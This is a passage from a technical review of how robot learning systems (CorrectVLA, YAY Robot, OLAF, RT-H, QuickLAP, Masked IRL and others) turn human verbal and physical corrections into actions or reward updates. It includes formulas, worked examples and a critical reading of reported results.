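A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts each clause of the sentence into four values. These are the dimension (one of the seven numbers in the VLA's action), the direction (plus or minus), the size ("slightly", "more" or "much") and the time window. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes the vertical dimension, minus, "more", and 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. Each size word stands for a range, measured as a fraction of the largest step that the controller allows. "Slightly" is 0.3 to 0.5, "more" is 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" is 0.8 to 1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a number w within the range and gives it the sign of the direction. The system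 then adds up the clauses for each dimension d:

δ(t, d) = Σ wₖ φₖ(t)

corrected action = policy's action + δ

The sum runs over the clauses k that concern dimension d. Outside the time window, φ is zero. Inside it, φ rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the nudge starts and ends gradually. If the policy is moving the arm down by 0.1 of the largest step and w is −0.6, the arm moves down by 0.7 of the largest step at the peak of the nudge. After the window closes, the policy alone controls the arm.

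These nudges are often very short. In one simulated task, π0.5 had to put a bowl in the top drawer, and the arm got stuck at the drawer until the 13.3-second limit ran out. A downward nudge in the first half second was enough for the policy to finish the task. The results over all the tests were as follows:

| Test with π0.5 | Without a correction | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks it had trained on | 93.1% success | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
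| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1% success | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
| Real arm, familiar object, in each of two conditions | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Real arm, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The simulation results make the method look better than it would be in regular use. The researchers applied each nudge only to episodes that had already failed, so it had no chance to spoil a success. When they applied one to all 50 episodes of a task with a mug and a microwave, it rescued 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes. The overall gain from a correction is

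gain = failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes ruined

For the microwave this comes to 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41, or −0.06. Success would drop from 82 to 76 percent.

The simulation also had no retry baseline, which *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) does include, so some of the 98 recoveries may have been luck. Kwon and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini provides some indirect evidence against this. GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote its own corrections in the same format, but recovered none in up to ten attempts. If these failures often went away on a second try, a few of those attempts should have worked by chance. But a badly aimed nudge can also ruin an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, so this test can't replace a retry baseline.

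Kwon and colleagues think the model's failure suggests that the person contributes a sense of magnitude and timing, rather than language itself. They tried only one small model with a simple prompt, but they doubt that a stronger one would close the gap. They point out that when GPT-6 Astra controls a robot directly, it makes errors in lift height, approach angle and timing even when it seems to have understood the task. That is some evidence for their view, but controlling an arm is a different task from judging from a recording how far the gripper missed.

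The results on the real arm are more convincing. The policy had a 95 percent success rate at picking up and placing objects until the researchers moved the robot's base, after which it often missed its grasp. For each failing run of ten trials, they wrote one correction, which took 40 to 80 seconds. They applied it to every trial in the run, so the results would also have included any trials it caused to fail. Without corrections, these runs had succeeded in at most two trials out of ten, so luck can't explain a rise to ten out of ten.

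But it's unclear how much the sentence itself mattered. All the failures on the picking task were missed grasps after the base had moved, and a constant offset to the arm's movements might have fixed them too. The researchers didn't test such an offset, or compare the sentence with a form where the person enters the four values directly. They also wrote all the corrections themselves, and a user who doesn't know the controller might judge sizes and times less well.

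The claim that a nudge can't fix the other failure modes has been only partly tested. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes, both planning failures, stayed at zero as predicted. But in simulation, Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only for tasks with execution misalignment, not for those with task misunderstanding or perception failure.

Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, fixed wrong-object failures with nudges rather than words. The user presses a key for one of six directions, and the system replaces the beginning of the policy's next planned movement with a push in that direction. The policy then generates the rest of the movement. For two instructions about coloured blocks, the policy picked up the wrong block every time without help, but succeeded every time with a push towards the correct block. When seven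 people used the keys on two household tasks, the success rate rose from 10 to 72.5 percent on one and from 16.7 to 93.8 percent on the other.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the person in Chan and Kao's system can steer throughout the task, whereas CorrectVLA replays a fixed nudge. They suggest that the limit comes more from fixing nudges in advance than from nudges themselves. Someone watching the arm can keep pushing it until the policy would naturally pick up the right object. Chan and Kao also consider language poorly suited to fine corrections in real time, and their results support the view that people mainly contribute magnitude and timing to such corrections.

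### What remains of the correction

Suppose someone says "stay away from the laptop, the mug has no lid", which combines a command with a stated reason. None of these systems has had a test with a sentence like that, but their designs make it fairly clear what would happen to it:

| System | What it could act on | What would remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost map | "Stay away from the laptop", as a cost around the laptop | The cost, which would also apply to a mug with a lid |
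| LILAC | The most similar sentence in its training data | Nothing, once the user presses the button |
| CorrectVLA | Neither half, until the person rewrites it as a movement such as "left, more, 1 to 2 seconds" | The movement, at the same moment in every later attempt, even if the laptop is somewhere else |

None of the three would act differently because of the lid. This matters most for the cost map because it keeps the command longest. The robot would go on taking detours with mugs that pose no danger, with no record of the condition that made the detour necessary. CorrectVLA would keep only a push to the left, without any reference to the laptop.

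Because these systems ignore reasons, they avoid the problem of handling false ones. "The mug has no lid" is a claim about the world, and it may be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) observes that systems that revise a robot's costs or share control with a person typically treat a correction as guidance to follow. The paper's text-based agent treats a factual correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations confirm or contradict it. A robot with a camera could check for a lid in the same way, but only if the words about the lid reached the part of the system that decides what to do.

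Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their system learns nothing from a correction and needs a new sentence for every new task or change in the setup. They consider it an open problem whether a policy can retain what the person meant and apply it in other situations.

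## Training a policy on the corrections it received

For a robot to keep a correction, someone has to turn it into a training example. Imitation learning needs observations paired with the right responses, but a spoken correction comes after the mistake, so the developer has to decide which moments it applies to. The correction is also in words, while most policies output motor actions. Some developers train the robot to produce the person's words, some train it to produce a short phrase about movement, and others train it to produce a new action in place of the one that went wrong.

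### The person's words as the robot's next command

In YAY Robot, by Shi and colleagues, the high-level policy of a two-armed robot looks at recent camera images every four seconds and issues a command. A correction goes through four steps:

1. The person says "stop", or "pardon" if they prefer, and then something like "move to the left".
2. Their words replace the high-level policy's command, and the low-level policy obeys them.
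3. The system saves the words with the camera images.
4. The researchers retrain the high-level policy on these pairs, mixed with its original training data, and then collect more corrections.

For the high-level policy, choosing a command is a multiple-choice question. It turns the images into a list of numbers h, and each command in the data has its own list e. The probability of command k is

P(k) = exp(cos(h, eₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, eⱼ)/τ)

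where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and τ sets how strongly the best match wins. Retraining raises the probability of the person's words in situations like the one where they spoke. The low-level policy stays frozen, so nobody has to record a motor action. The robot learns when to tell itself "move to the left", and it must already know how to do it.

That knowledge took a lot of work. People operated the arms by hand and said into a microphone what they were about to do. For one task, packing a bag, this produced 41,517 narrated segments with 1,054 different commands. When operators watched a trial run and wished they could tell the robot to adjust its gripper, they added that adjustment to the data. The corrections that came later were few by comparison:

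| Task | Correction segments (share of original data) | Success before | Gain with a person correcting live | Gain after retraining, nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a bag | 2,028 (5%) | 65% for one item, 20% for two, 0% for three | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Scooping three ingredients of trail mix into a bag | 292 (4%) | 55% for one, 35% for two, 20% for three | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
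| Wiping sticky sweets off a plate | 348 (11%) | 85% for picking up plate and sponge, 60% for the wiping | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

The gains are given as ranges because they varied across the stages of each task. With 20 trials per test, a gain of 15 percentage points is only three more successes, but the success rate rose at every stage of all three tasks. Before retraining, the robot had never packed all three items, and afterward it did so in at least four of 20 trials.

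The retrained policy also began to correct itself, issuing "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when something caught on the bag. It had rarely done this before, even though its original data also contained corrections. This suggests that the new data mainly taught it when a correction was needed.

Even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect, which Shi and colleagues attributed to the low-level policy. They compared their system with a single policy that took no commands, with a fixed script of commands, and with GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. They didn't compare it with a policy retrained on the same amount of correction by hand, so the results show that correcting the robot in words helped, but not that it was the best use of the operators' time.

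### A new action in place of the old one

OLAF, by Liu and colleagues, improves a policy that takes no language as input, so OLAF must convert the person's words into actions. After the user stops the robot and types a correction, GPT-4 receives the correction, the numerical positions of the robot and the objects, and a list of possible actions, each a movement in one dimension.

In one sample prompt, the gripper is at (21, 3, 90) and a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83). The correction is "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." GPT-4 has eight choices: moving the gripper 20 units either way along x, y or z, or turning it in either direction. The nut is 32 units away along x, 10 along y and 7 along z, so the sensible choice is −20 along x. The system adds this step to what the robot did and writes the result over the robot's actions from just before the stop. Replacing a logged action or command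 with the one that a correction implies is called relabelling. The policy then imitates the edited log and its original demonstrations, without using the sentence about the nut.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the sentence mattered by taking it away. These are averages over their four simulated tasks:

| What the policy learned from | Average success |
|---|---|
| The robot's own actions up to the stop, unchanged | 46.0% |
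| Actions that GPT-4 relabelled without seeing any correction | 55.4% |
| Actions relabelled with a short correction ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Actions relabelled with a longer one that gave a direction | 63.8% |

About half the improvement came from the press of the stop button alone, without any words. GPT-4 already had the task and the location of everything, and the stop indicated where in the log to look. Naming the object added only two points to that, while giving a direction added eight. The results varied widely by task. On a task with a coffee machine, 29 of the 35 points gained needed no words, but on two tasks that required precise insertion, the longer corrections accounted for nearly all the improvement. None of the corrections had to give a reason, so the experiment measures the value of better commands.

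Learning from words alone also did worse than learning from takeovers by hand. When the policy also learned from a person's physical corrections, without relabelling, it averaged 81.3 percent on the same four tasks. Relabelling raised that to about 86 percent. Sirius, which gives less weight to the moments before a takeover and uses no words, reached 87.4 percent, and adding OLAF raised that only to 88.3 percent.

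On a real robot arm, again with both kinds of correction, relabelling raised the success rate from 35.3 to 73.5 percent on one task and from 52.9 to 70.6 percent on another. Each figure comes from one training run and 34 trials. The policy trained without relabelling copied some of the robot's mistakes. When the log included the arm dropping an object and a person then correcting the mistake, the policy learned both the drop and the correction, but didn't always succeed at the correction.

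### Corrections as short phrases about movement

*RT-H* uses simple language as an intermediate step between the task and the motor action. At each step, a large vision-language model generates a phrase for the movement the task calls for, such as "move arm forward". The same model then generates an action based on the phrase, the task and the image.

The phrases in the original training data come from the robot's recorded movements. A program finds the directions in which the robot moved most, ignores small movements and describes the rest in phrases such as "move arm forward and close gripper". This yields more than 2,500 phrases. The researchers had tried asking people to write the phrases, but people were inconsistent and misjudged directions because of the camera angle.

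To correct the robot, a person presses a key and types a new phrase, or uses a hotkey for a common one. The model still adapts the movement to the scene. In one task, the robot responded to "move arm left" by bringing a packet of oatmeal just above a bowl, and in another by fitting a lid onto a jar. For training, the system stores the phrase with the image. As in YAY Robot, the corrections retrain only the choice of phrase. Here, though, one model chooses both the phrase and the movement, so its movements may also change slightly.

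The researchers collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, leaving out any that failed. After training on these episodes, the policy's average success rate rose from 40 to 63 percent. The researchers also retrained RT-2, an earlier model that maps tasks directly to actions, on 30 episodes per task in which a person took over with virtual-reality controls. Its success rate fell from 25 to 13 percent.

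This is the most direct comparison of words with teleoperation in this group of studies, but both the model and the type of correction changed. RT-2 has a different design from RT-H and started from a lower success rate, and nobody retrained RT-H on the teleoperated corrections. *RT-H* suggests that 30 episodes in a single round may have been too few, and that the movements of a person at the controls differ too much from those in the original data. A separate test supports the second explanation. When the researchers trained RT-H on both the phrases and the actions from its corrected episodes, it gained 9 points, compared with 23 from the phrases alone, even though RT-H had produced those actions itself.

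So there is some evidence that short phrases are an efficient format for learning, but they don't necessarily give the robot more information about the person. If a program can derive a phrase from the movement, such as "left" after a push to the left, the phrase adds no information to an action-only log. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) describes a "talk-and-tweak" scheme that produces phrases this way. A person corrects the arm by hand, a rule adds up how far the arm moved in each direction, and the system stores a matching command as the "talk". The training set then contains language for every correction, even if the person said nothing.

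### Coaching a robot through a new task

The same two-level approach now works with much more capable models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that follows step-by-step instructions closely enough for a person to talk it through a task it wasn't deliberately trained on. For example, a coach can get it to put a sweet potato into an air fryer by saying "open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato" and so on for up to five minutes, but the model can't do the task when given only its name.

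The developers then train a copy of the model as a high-level policy that supplies the next instruction. On five tasks, the robot working alone did about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to operate the arms to teach it. Unlike YAY Robot's, this high-level policy receives the earlier instructions as well as the images. In principle, this could let it interpret sentences such as "no, the other one", which make sense only given what came before.

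A coach, however, mostly describes the next step whether or not anything has gone wrong, so coaching is closer to a spoken or written demonstration than to correction. A record of it shows the order of the steps, but rarely what the coach would have objected to.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) starts with a vision-language model's descriptions of what a robot is doing, and searches similar sentences for ones that make a frozen VLA perform better than the original instruction. It then trains a policy to produce such sentences, with a safeguard against steering the robot unnecessarily in unfamiliar situations. This method selects sentences only by their effect on the robot, so it would keep a remark like "it is torn" only if the remark changed what the VLA did.

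YAY Robot may have a milder form of the same bias. If someone gives a reason and the arms don't respond, they will probably try a plain command next, and frequent users will learn to start with commands. The recorded corrections would then reflect what the low-level policy could carry out as well as what people wanted to say.

### The seconds before anyone speaks

Liu and colleagues put the usual delay between a robot's mistake and the person's reaction at one to two seconds. The log for that period shows the robot doing the wrong thing, with no sign of disapproval. Developers have tried several ways of dealing with it:

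- **Delete it.** When people recorded the original data for YAY Robot, they pressed one foot pedal before an instruction and another before a correction. The system then dropped whatever led up to a correction. In a test with a policy that took no commands, this raised success at packing one item from 10 to 25 percent, but it made little difference with the trail mix.
- **Keep it as part of the correction.** YAY Robot also saves the two seconds before each live intervention and uses them in retraining.
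- **Overwrite it.** OLAF gives every step in the period the same new action. Asking GPT-4 about each step separately took about 15 times as many queries and raised success on one task only from 59.0 to 60.7 percent.
- **Label it.** Ai and colleagues keep failures in the training data, but people mark the segments that contain a mistake. In use, the prompt always includes "Mistake: false", which asks the model for the other kind of behaviour.

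Of these, only the label lets the robot learn from the mistake as an example of what not to do, although a true-or-false label does not record what was wrong.

The other three methods depend on knowing when the mistake began, which a fixed delay often gets wrong. Suppose a robot chooses a torn bag, and the person notices the tear four seconds later, when the arm lifts the bag into the light. A two-second window would cover the lift, which was fine, and miss the choice of bag. People can also intervene before a mistake happens. Shi and colleagues mention people who told the robot to adjust its scoop before it spilled any nuts. The preceding two seconds may then contain no mistake, and a system that overwrote them would be replacing good actions.

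A stated reason would help determine how far back a correction should apply, because it can identify the mistake. "It is torn" implies that the robot's mistake was choosing that bag, however long ago it did so. None of these systems uses the content of a correction in this way.

### "Not that bag, it is torn"

Robot developers know that people say things like this. *Hi Robot*, also from Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a user who tells a robot to get lower, "otherwise you'll keep missing". In another example, the user says "That's not trash!", which is a fact about an object, and the robot has to work out what to do.

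Imagine two clear plastic bags on a table. The robot reaches for the one on the right, and the person says "not that bag, it is torn". Nobody has tested these systems with that sentence, but their designs suggest what would reach the training set:

| System | What would probably enter the training set |
|---|---|
| YAY Robot | The whole sentence, if the person leaves it at that, or "pick up the left bag", if they have to rephrase it |
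| OLAF | A step to the left, repeated over the moments before the stop |
| RT-H | "Move arm left" |
| π0.7, with a coach | "Pick up the bag on the left" |

YAY Robot could store the full sentence "not that bag, it is torn", but that might not help much. The retrained high-level policy would learn to issue the sentence in similar scenes, and the low-level policy would still have to be able to act on it. In OLAF, GPT-4 would receive the word "torn", but its prompt gives positions and angles, so nothing in the prompt would show which bag was torn.

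Reducing a correction to a command loses the condition that made the command right. "Pick up the left bag" was right because the right-hand bag had a tear in it. If the torn bag is on the left tomorrow, the same command is wrong, and if both bags are sound, it doesn't matter which one the robot takes. The command also leaves out the refusal, the part of the correction that says what not to do. Imitation learning copies examples of what to do and has no natural place for examples of what not to do. The mistake label in π0.7 comes closest to providing one.

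The image may still contain what the command leaves out. If the tear is visible, a policy could learn from corrections to choose the intact bag, but it would probably need several to identify the tear as the reason. Suppose the rejected bag differs from the other in 64 visible ways besides the tear, such as its side of the table, its creases and its distance from the gripper. If each difference has an even chance of also fitting the next correction, about 32 will still fit after two corrections, 16 after three, and one after seven. A learner that understood "it is torn" could rule out all 64 after the first. Neural networks don't eliminate explanations this neatly, and chance won't separate the tear from a confounded feature, such as a brand of bag that tears easily.

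The tear also has to show up in the image. Ai and colleagues shrink each camera picture to 448 pixels on a side. If the picture covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 2 millimetres, and a 5-millimetre tear in clear plastic spans two or three pixels. A camera on the robot's wrist would show it better from close up. If none of the cameras picks up the tear, it is a hidden cue, and the corrections will look inconsistent.

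One way to keep the condition is to look for the reason behind a correction instead of treating the correction as a pair to imitate. *OopsieRecover* (2026) criticises imitation methods for needing many corrections in similar situations, when a person could draw a general principle from a few. Its system gives a vision-language model the scene, the robot's original movement, the person's intervention and a description in words, and asks for possible explanations. It tests these explanations and turns them into cost functions that apply only under certain conditions, which then steer a VLA without retraining it. For the bags, the result could be a penalty on picking up any bag with a tear. The model would have to infer that reason if the person said only "move left", but if they said "it is torn", they have already given the reason and the model mainly has to find the tear.

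## Inferring what the person cares about from words and motion together

A person who pushes a robot and speaks at the same time gives it two pieces of evidence about the same preference. The push shows roughly how far to move, which the words rarely do, but it changes several features at once. The words may single out one of those features. QuickLAP combines the push and the words in one update of the reward weights. It first appeared in November 2025, and Abi Nader and colleagues presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

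### Two questions for a language model

Most of the tests use a simulated car. When the driver turns the wheel and says something, QuickLAP queries GPT-4o twice about what the driver said. Both prompts describe every feature and give its ΔΦ, which is how much the driver's correction changed it.

The first call returns a relevance mask r, with a 1 for each feature the sentence is about and a 0 for the rest. The prompt includes a warning that a feature can be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. For example, when a car swerves around a traffic cone, its position in the lane changes a lot, but only as a side effect.

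For each feature, the second call returns a shift μ, the amount by which the feature's weight should go up or down, and a confidence m between 0 and 1. "Stay away from cones" should produce a large shift and high confidence for the cone. "Stay away!", shouted near a cone and a puddle, should mark both as relevant, with smaller shifts and lower confidence.

Abi Nader and colleagues say the words supply the "why" of a correction, though a sentence such as "steer clear of the cone" is a command that gives no reason. If the driver did give a reason, the system would still reduce the sentence to the same three numbers per feature, and the update would use only those.

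### One formula for both kinds of evidence

Let x be the change in one feature's weight. QuickLAP picks the x that maximises

x ΔΦ − Λx²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the physical correction, as in the older rule for learning from pushes. The second penalises any move away from the old weight, and Λ sets how heavily. The third penalises disagreement with the language model's shift, and a larger σ² makes that penalty weaker. The mask and the confidence set the two strengths:

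Λ = 1 / [α(r + ε)]

σ² = k(1 − m) / (m + ε)

Here α and k are scale constants, and ε stands for small constants that prevent division by zero. A feature with a 0 in the mask gets a very large Λ, so its weight hardly changes. A confidence near 1 makes σ² small, which keeps x close to μ.

At the maximum, the slope of the first expression is zero, so ΔΦ − Λx − (x − μ)/σ² = 0. Solving for x gives the update:

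new θ = old θ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

The same change in weight is easier to read as an average:

x = (1 − κ) × ΔΦ/Λ + κ × μ, where κ = 1/(Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ/Λ is the change that the motion would cause by itself, after the mask. κ is the share that goes to the words.

Suppose a driver swerves away from a cone and says "stay away from the cones". The swerve also takes the car away from a puddle and off the centre of its lane. With made-up outputs from the language model, both scale constants at 1 and both small constants at 0.01, the calculation runs as follows:

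| | Cone distance | Puddle distance | Lane alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference ΔΦ | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Mask r | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence m | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift μ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Λ | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| σ² | 0.247 | 100 | 100 |
| Change from motion alone | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Change from motion and mask | 1.01 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Change from the full update | 1.40 | 0.008 | −0.005 |

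From the motion alone, the car would learn to avoid cones, to avoid puddles almost as much, and to care less about staying in its lane. The mask almost eliminates the second and third lessons. The shift then strengthens the first. For the cone, κ is 0.80, so the result is 0.20 × 1.01 + 0.80 × 1.5, or about 1.40. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix squares the expression for σ², which would make it 1.47 and leave the other two as they are.)

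The software caps each shift at five times the size of the feature difference, so the words can have less effect than the formula alone would allow. If a correction leaves a feature unchanged, the cap is zero. Words can therefore select among the features that the motion changed and amplify them, but they can't introduce new ones. For example, if someone pushed a robot arm sideways without tilting the mug and added "and keep it level", the robot would learn nothing about tilt.

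The motion can also count twice. It enters the update as ΔΦ, but GPT-4o has already used it to choose μ, and the second prompt lists the weights that an update from the motion alone would produce. The formula still treats the shift as separate evidence.

### Simulated people and a scream

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on simulated people whose true weights they had chosen. They measured the error by normalising the learned and true weights, so that only relative importance counted, and averaging the squared differences:

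| Scene | Motion alone | Motion and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with an obstacle on the way to its goal | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, with another car as well | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, with several cones, puddles and cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The abstract claims that error fell by over 70 percent. That fits the two simplest roads, where it fell by 70 and 87 percent, but it fell by only 56 percent for the arm, and by 23 and 35 percent on the roads with other cars. The results on those last roads were probably weaker because the simulated driver cared most about other cars, while every sentence was about the cone.

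In this test, nearly all the improvement for the arm came from the shift, the language model's estimate of how much the weight should change. The mask, which picks out the weight to change, made almost no difference. That is a little surprising, because words seem best suited to identifying the relevant feature.

A language-only variant removed the motion from the update and kept only the shift from the words. Its error on the arm was 0.043, slightly lower than the full system's but well within the margin of error. However, its language model still received the feature differences in the prompt. Another version gave GPT-4o the sentence without any information about the motion or the current weights. The error was much higher because it was unclear what "Careful!" or "Stay away!" referred to.

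None of the variants gave the language model the motion without any words, a comparison Liu and colleagues included in their test of relabelling, so it's hard to tell how much the sentences contributed. The results for individual sentences suggest that much of the improvement came from the model's general knowledge. Averaged over the four roads, "Steer clear of the cone" reduced the error from 0.514 to 0.167. "Be careful", which names no object, reduced it to 0.277, about two-thirds as large a reduction.

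One of the six utterances for the robot arm was "AHH!". It has no separate score, but the reported spread across the six is small enough that even the worst must have had an error below about 0.075, compared with 0.102 for motion alone. The scream conveyed alarm, but GPT-4o inferred that the alarm was about the obstacle, based on a list of features and which ones people usually worry about. The inference was correct here because the simulated person had ordinary preferences, and it would probably be less useful for someone with unusual ones.

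### What changed with real drivers

Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while speaking into a microphone. Much as in the simulations, the full system and the language-only variant performed similarly, and both did better than motion alone.

The study of 15 non-experts had a different outcome. Each participant sat at a gaming steering wheel, watched the driving they were supposed to teach, corrected the car by hand and voice, and watched what it had learned. They did this once for each method, in a different scene each time. The full system had significantly lower error than both alternatives, and participants preferred it to both. They also rated it more understandable and collaborative than learning from motion alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Most of the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, which is fairly weak evidence from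 15 people.

The language-only variant did worse because real participants didn't talk in terms of the car's features. The simulated sentences were nearly all about avoiding some object, and the car had a feature for distance from that object. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane". The car's lane feature measured how well the car stayed in the middle of its current lane, so the left lane scored as highly as the right one. A language model that matched "lane" to "lane alignment" could raise that feature's weight and make the car more likely to stay in the lane with the cone.

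When GPT-4o gives a poor match low confidence, the full update relies mostly on the steering, which did take the car away from the cone. The language-only variant can use only the words. Abi Nader and colleagues conclude much the same, that physical corrections make the system robust to indirect language.

The delay was longer than "real time" suggests. Recording took about a second, transcription one or two more, and each of the two calls to the language model between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds, for a total of 2.8 to 6 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 39 to 83 metres in that time. The driver has already steered round the cone by then, so the update is useful for the next one. The researchers expect that smaller models could bring the delay below a second.

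### When words and motion disagree

One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. An update from motion alone would have taught the car to drive towards obstacles. According to Abi Nader and colleagues, the confidence-weighted average prevented this.

Whether it does so depends heavily on a single number. Take the cone from the worked example and reverse the steering, so that ΔΦ is −1.0 while the words still propose a shift of +1.5:

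| Confidence in the words | Change in the cone's weight |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.01 |
| 0.39 | about 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 |

At a confidence of 0.3, the car would still learn the wrong lesson, though a weaker one than the −1.0 it would learn from motion alone. The confidence value comes from GPT-4o, and the method assumes that it is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that high confidence goes with correct shifts. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this assumption or measured how the system handles contradictions in general.

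The rule also cannot identify whether the words or the steering were wrong. In the study, the researchers knew the steering was wrong because they had chosen the target behaviour. But people also mix up words. A driver who says "keep left" and calmly steers right has most likely said the wrong word, yet "keep left" is specific enough to get a high confidence. Sometimes both are right, as when the only way round a cone briefly takes the car closer to it. Then the words describe what the driver wants in general, and the steering is the best available compromise.

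When the signals from the sentence and the steering are averaged, a change of zero could mean that both were weak or that they were strong and opposite. It would be worth asking the driver only in the second case. A log that keeps the sentence and the steering separately, along with the resulting weights, would let someone find these cases later.

Another participant's pronunciation of "cone" was transcribed as "coin". The prompt listed a feature for cones but none for coins, and the language model correctly interpreted the word as "cone". If the driver had meant something that really was missing from the list, the model might have substituted the closest listed object, and QuickLAP would have updated that object's weight.

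### Relevance masks for demonstrations

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, also uses a language model to turn a sentence into a list of ones and zeros. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from behaviour. Masked IRL learns from demonstrations, not from mid-task corrections.

In QuickLAP, the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, while in Masked IRL it is a neural network that takes the sentence and 19 numbers describing the scene. Twelve of these numbers give the position and rotation of the gripper, and the others locate the person, the laptop and the table. With only a few demonstrations, a network this flexible might learn to reward paths based on how close they come to the person, even though the demonstrator was only going around the laptop.

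For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the position of the gripper and the position of the laptop, and zeros for everything else. During training, the system adds random noise to one number at a time and checks whether the reward changes. It penalises any change that comes from a number with a zero in the mask:

mask loss = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

In this formula, s is the state of the scene, r(s) is its reward given the sentence, and mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, not a confidence as in QuickLAP. The full calculation also sums this over every moment of every demonstration. If shifting the person's position changes the reward from 0.62 to 0.50, the penalty is 0.12. Shifting the laptop adds no penalty, because 1 − m is zero. Training minimises the usual loss for explaining the demonstrations plus λ times the mask loss, so λ sets how strictly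 the network must ignore the masked numbers.

Hwang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replacing the masked numbers with zeros before the network receives them. This worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If a number is deleted by mistake, the network cannot recover it, whereas strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty.

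This is a reason to be wary of the mask in QuickLAP, which is much closer to deletion. In its experiments, the small constant in Λ was one millionth, so a feature that the first call wrongly marked as irrelevant would have kept almost the same weight regardless of the steering or the second call's output.

The researchers scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two new paths higher. Masked IRL did up to 15 percent better than the same kind of network without masks and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. It performed well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. For a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The robot had to choose the best of a set of recorded paths. With Masked IRL, its choices fell short of the best path by 45 percent less than with the unmasked network, or 59 percent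 less when the masks were perfect.

A zero means different things in the two systems. In QuickLAP, it means the sentence gives no reason to change the weight, so the car keeps what it had already learned. In Masked IRL, it means the reward shouldn't depend on that number, which makes sense if the instruction covers everything the demonstrator cares about, as the instructions in the simulation were meant to.

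A correction usually addresses one thing that is going wrong. If someone has already taught a robot to keep the mug upright and now says "stay away from the laptop", they still want the mug upright. Anyone who used Masked IRL's training method on a log of corrections would have to combine each sentence with the earlier ones, or the robot would learn to ignore the mug's tilt.

### Repairing "stay away"

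Masked IRL's simulated instructions were sometimes deliberately incomplete. Some left out the object, as in "Stay away", and others left out what to do about it, as in "Table". To fill the gap, the system gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. GPT-5 then compares the two paths and looks for a difference that the instruction could be describing.

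Suppose the shortest path passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person, while the demonstrated path passes 40 centimetres from the laptop and still about 60 from the person. "Stay away" then probably refers to the laptop. If the demonstrated path stays far from two objects, the model can return a sentence about each. The idea of comparing two paths comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024).

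The repaired instructions included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. There were three possible objects and two possible relations, so a random guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was missing. GPT-5 usually returned only one sentence, so it didn't reach 76.4 percent by listing every option.

Two scores show how the repair affected the masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask included:

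| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Repaired | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

When the instruction was ambiguous, nearly half the numbers marked as relevant were irrelevant. Repairing the instruction removed many of these errors but slightly reduced recall, probably because a wrong repair excludes the right object. Hwang and colleagues found that the network trained on repaired instructions generalised best to new preferences. The test was somewhat generous, though, because they ran the repair five times and trained on the most accurate run, which someone without the correct answers couldn't identify.

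The shortest path is a stand-in for what the robot would have done without guidance. A mid-task correction doesn't require a stand-in, because the log already contains the robot's path up to the intervention and often its plan for the rest of the task. That should make "stay away" easier to interpret. A person demonstrating a task might take a detour for many reasons, including habit, but a person who intervenes is reacting to something the robot did or was about to do.

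Whichever comparison it uses, the repaired sentence is still GPT-5's guess, so a log should store it alongside the original words.

### Features that are not on the list

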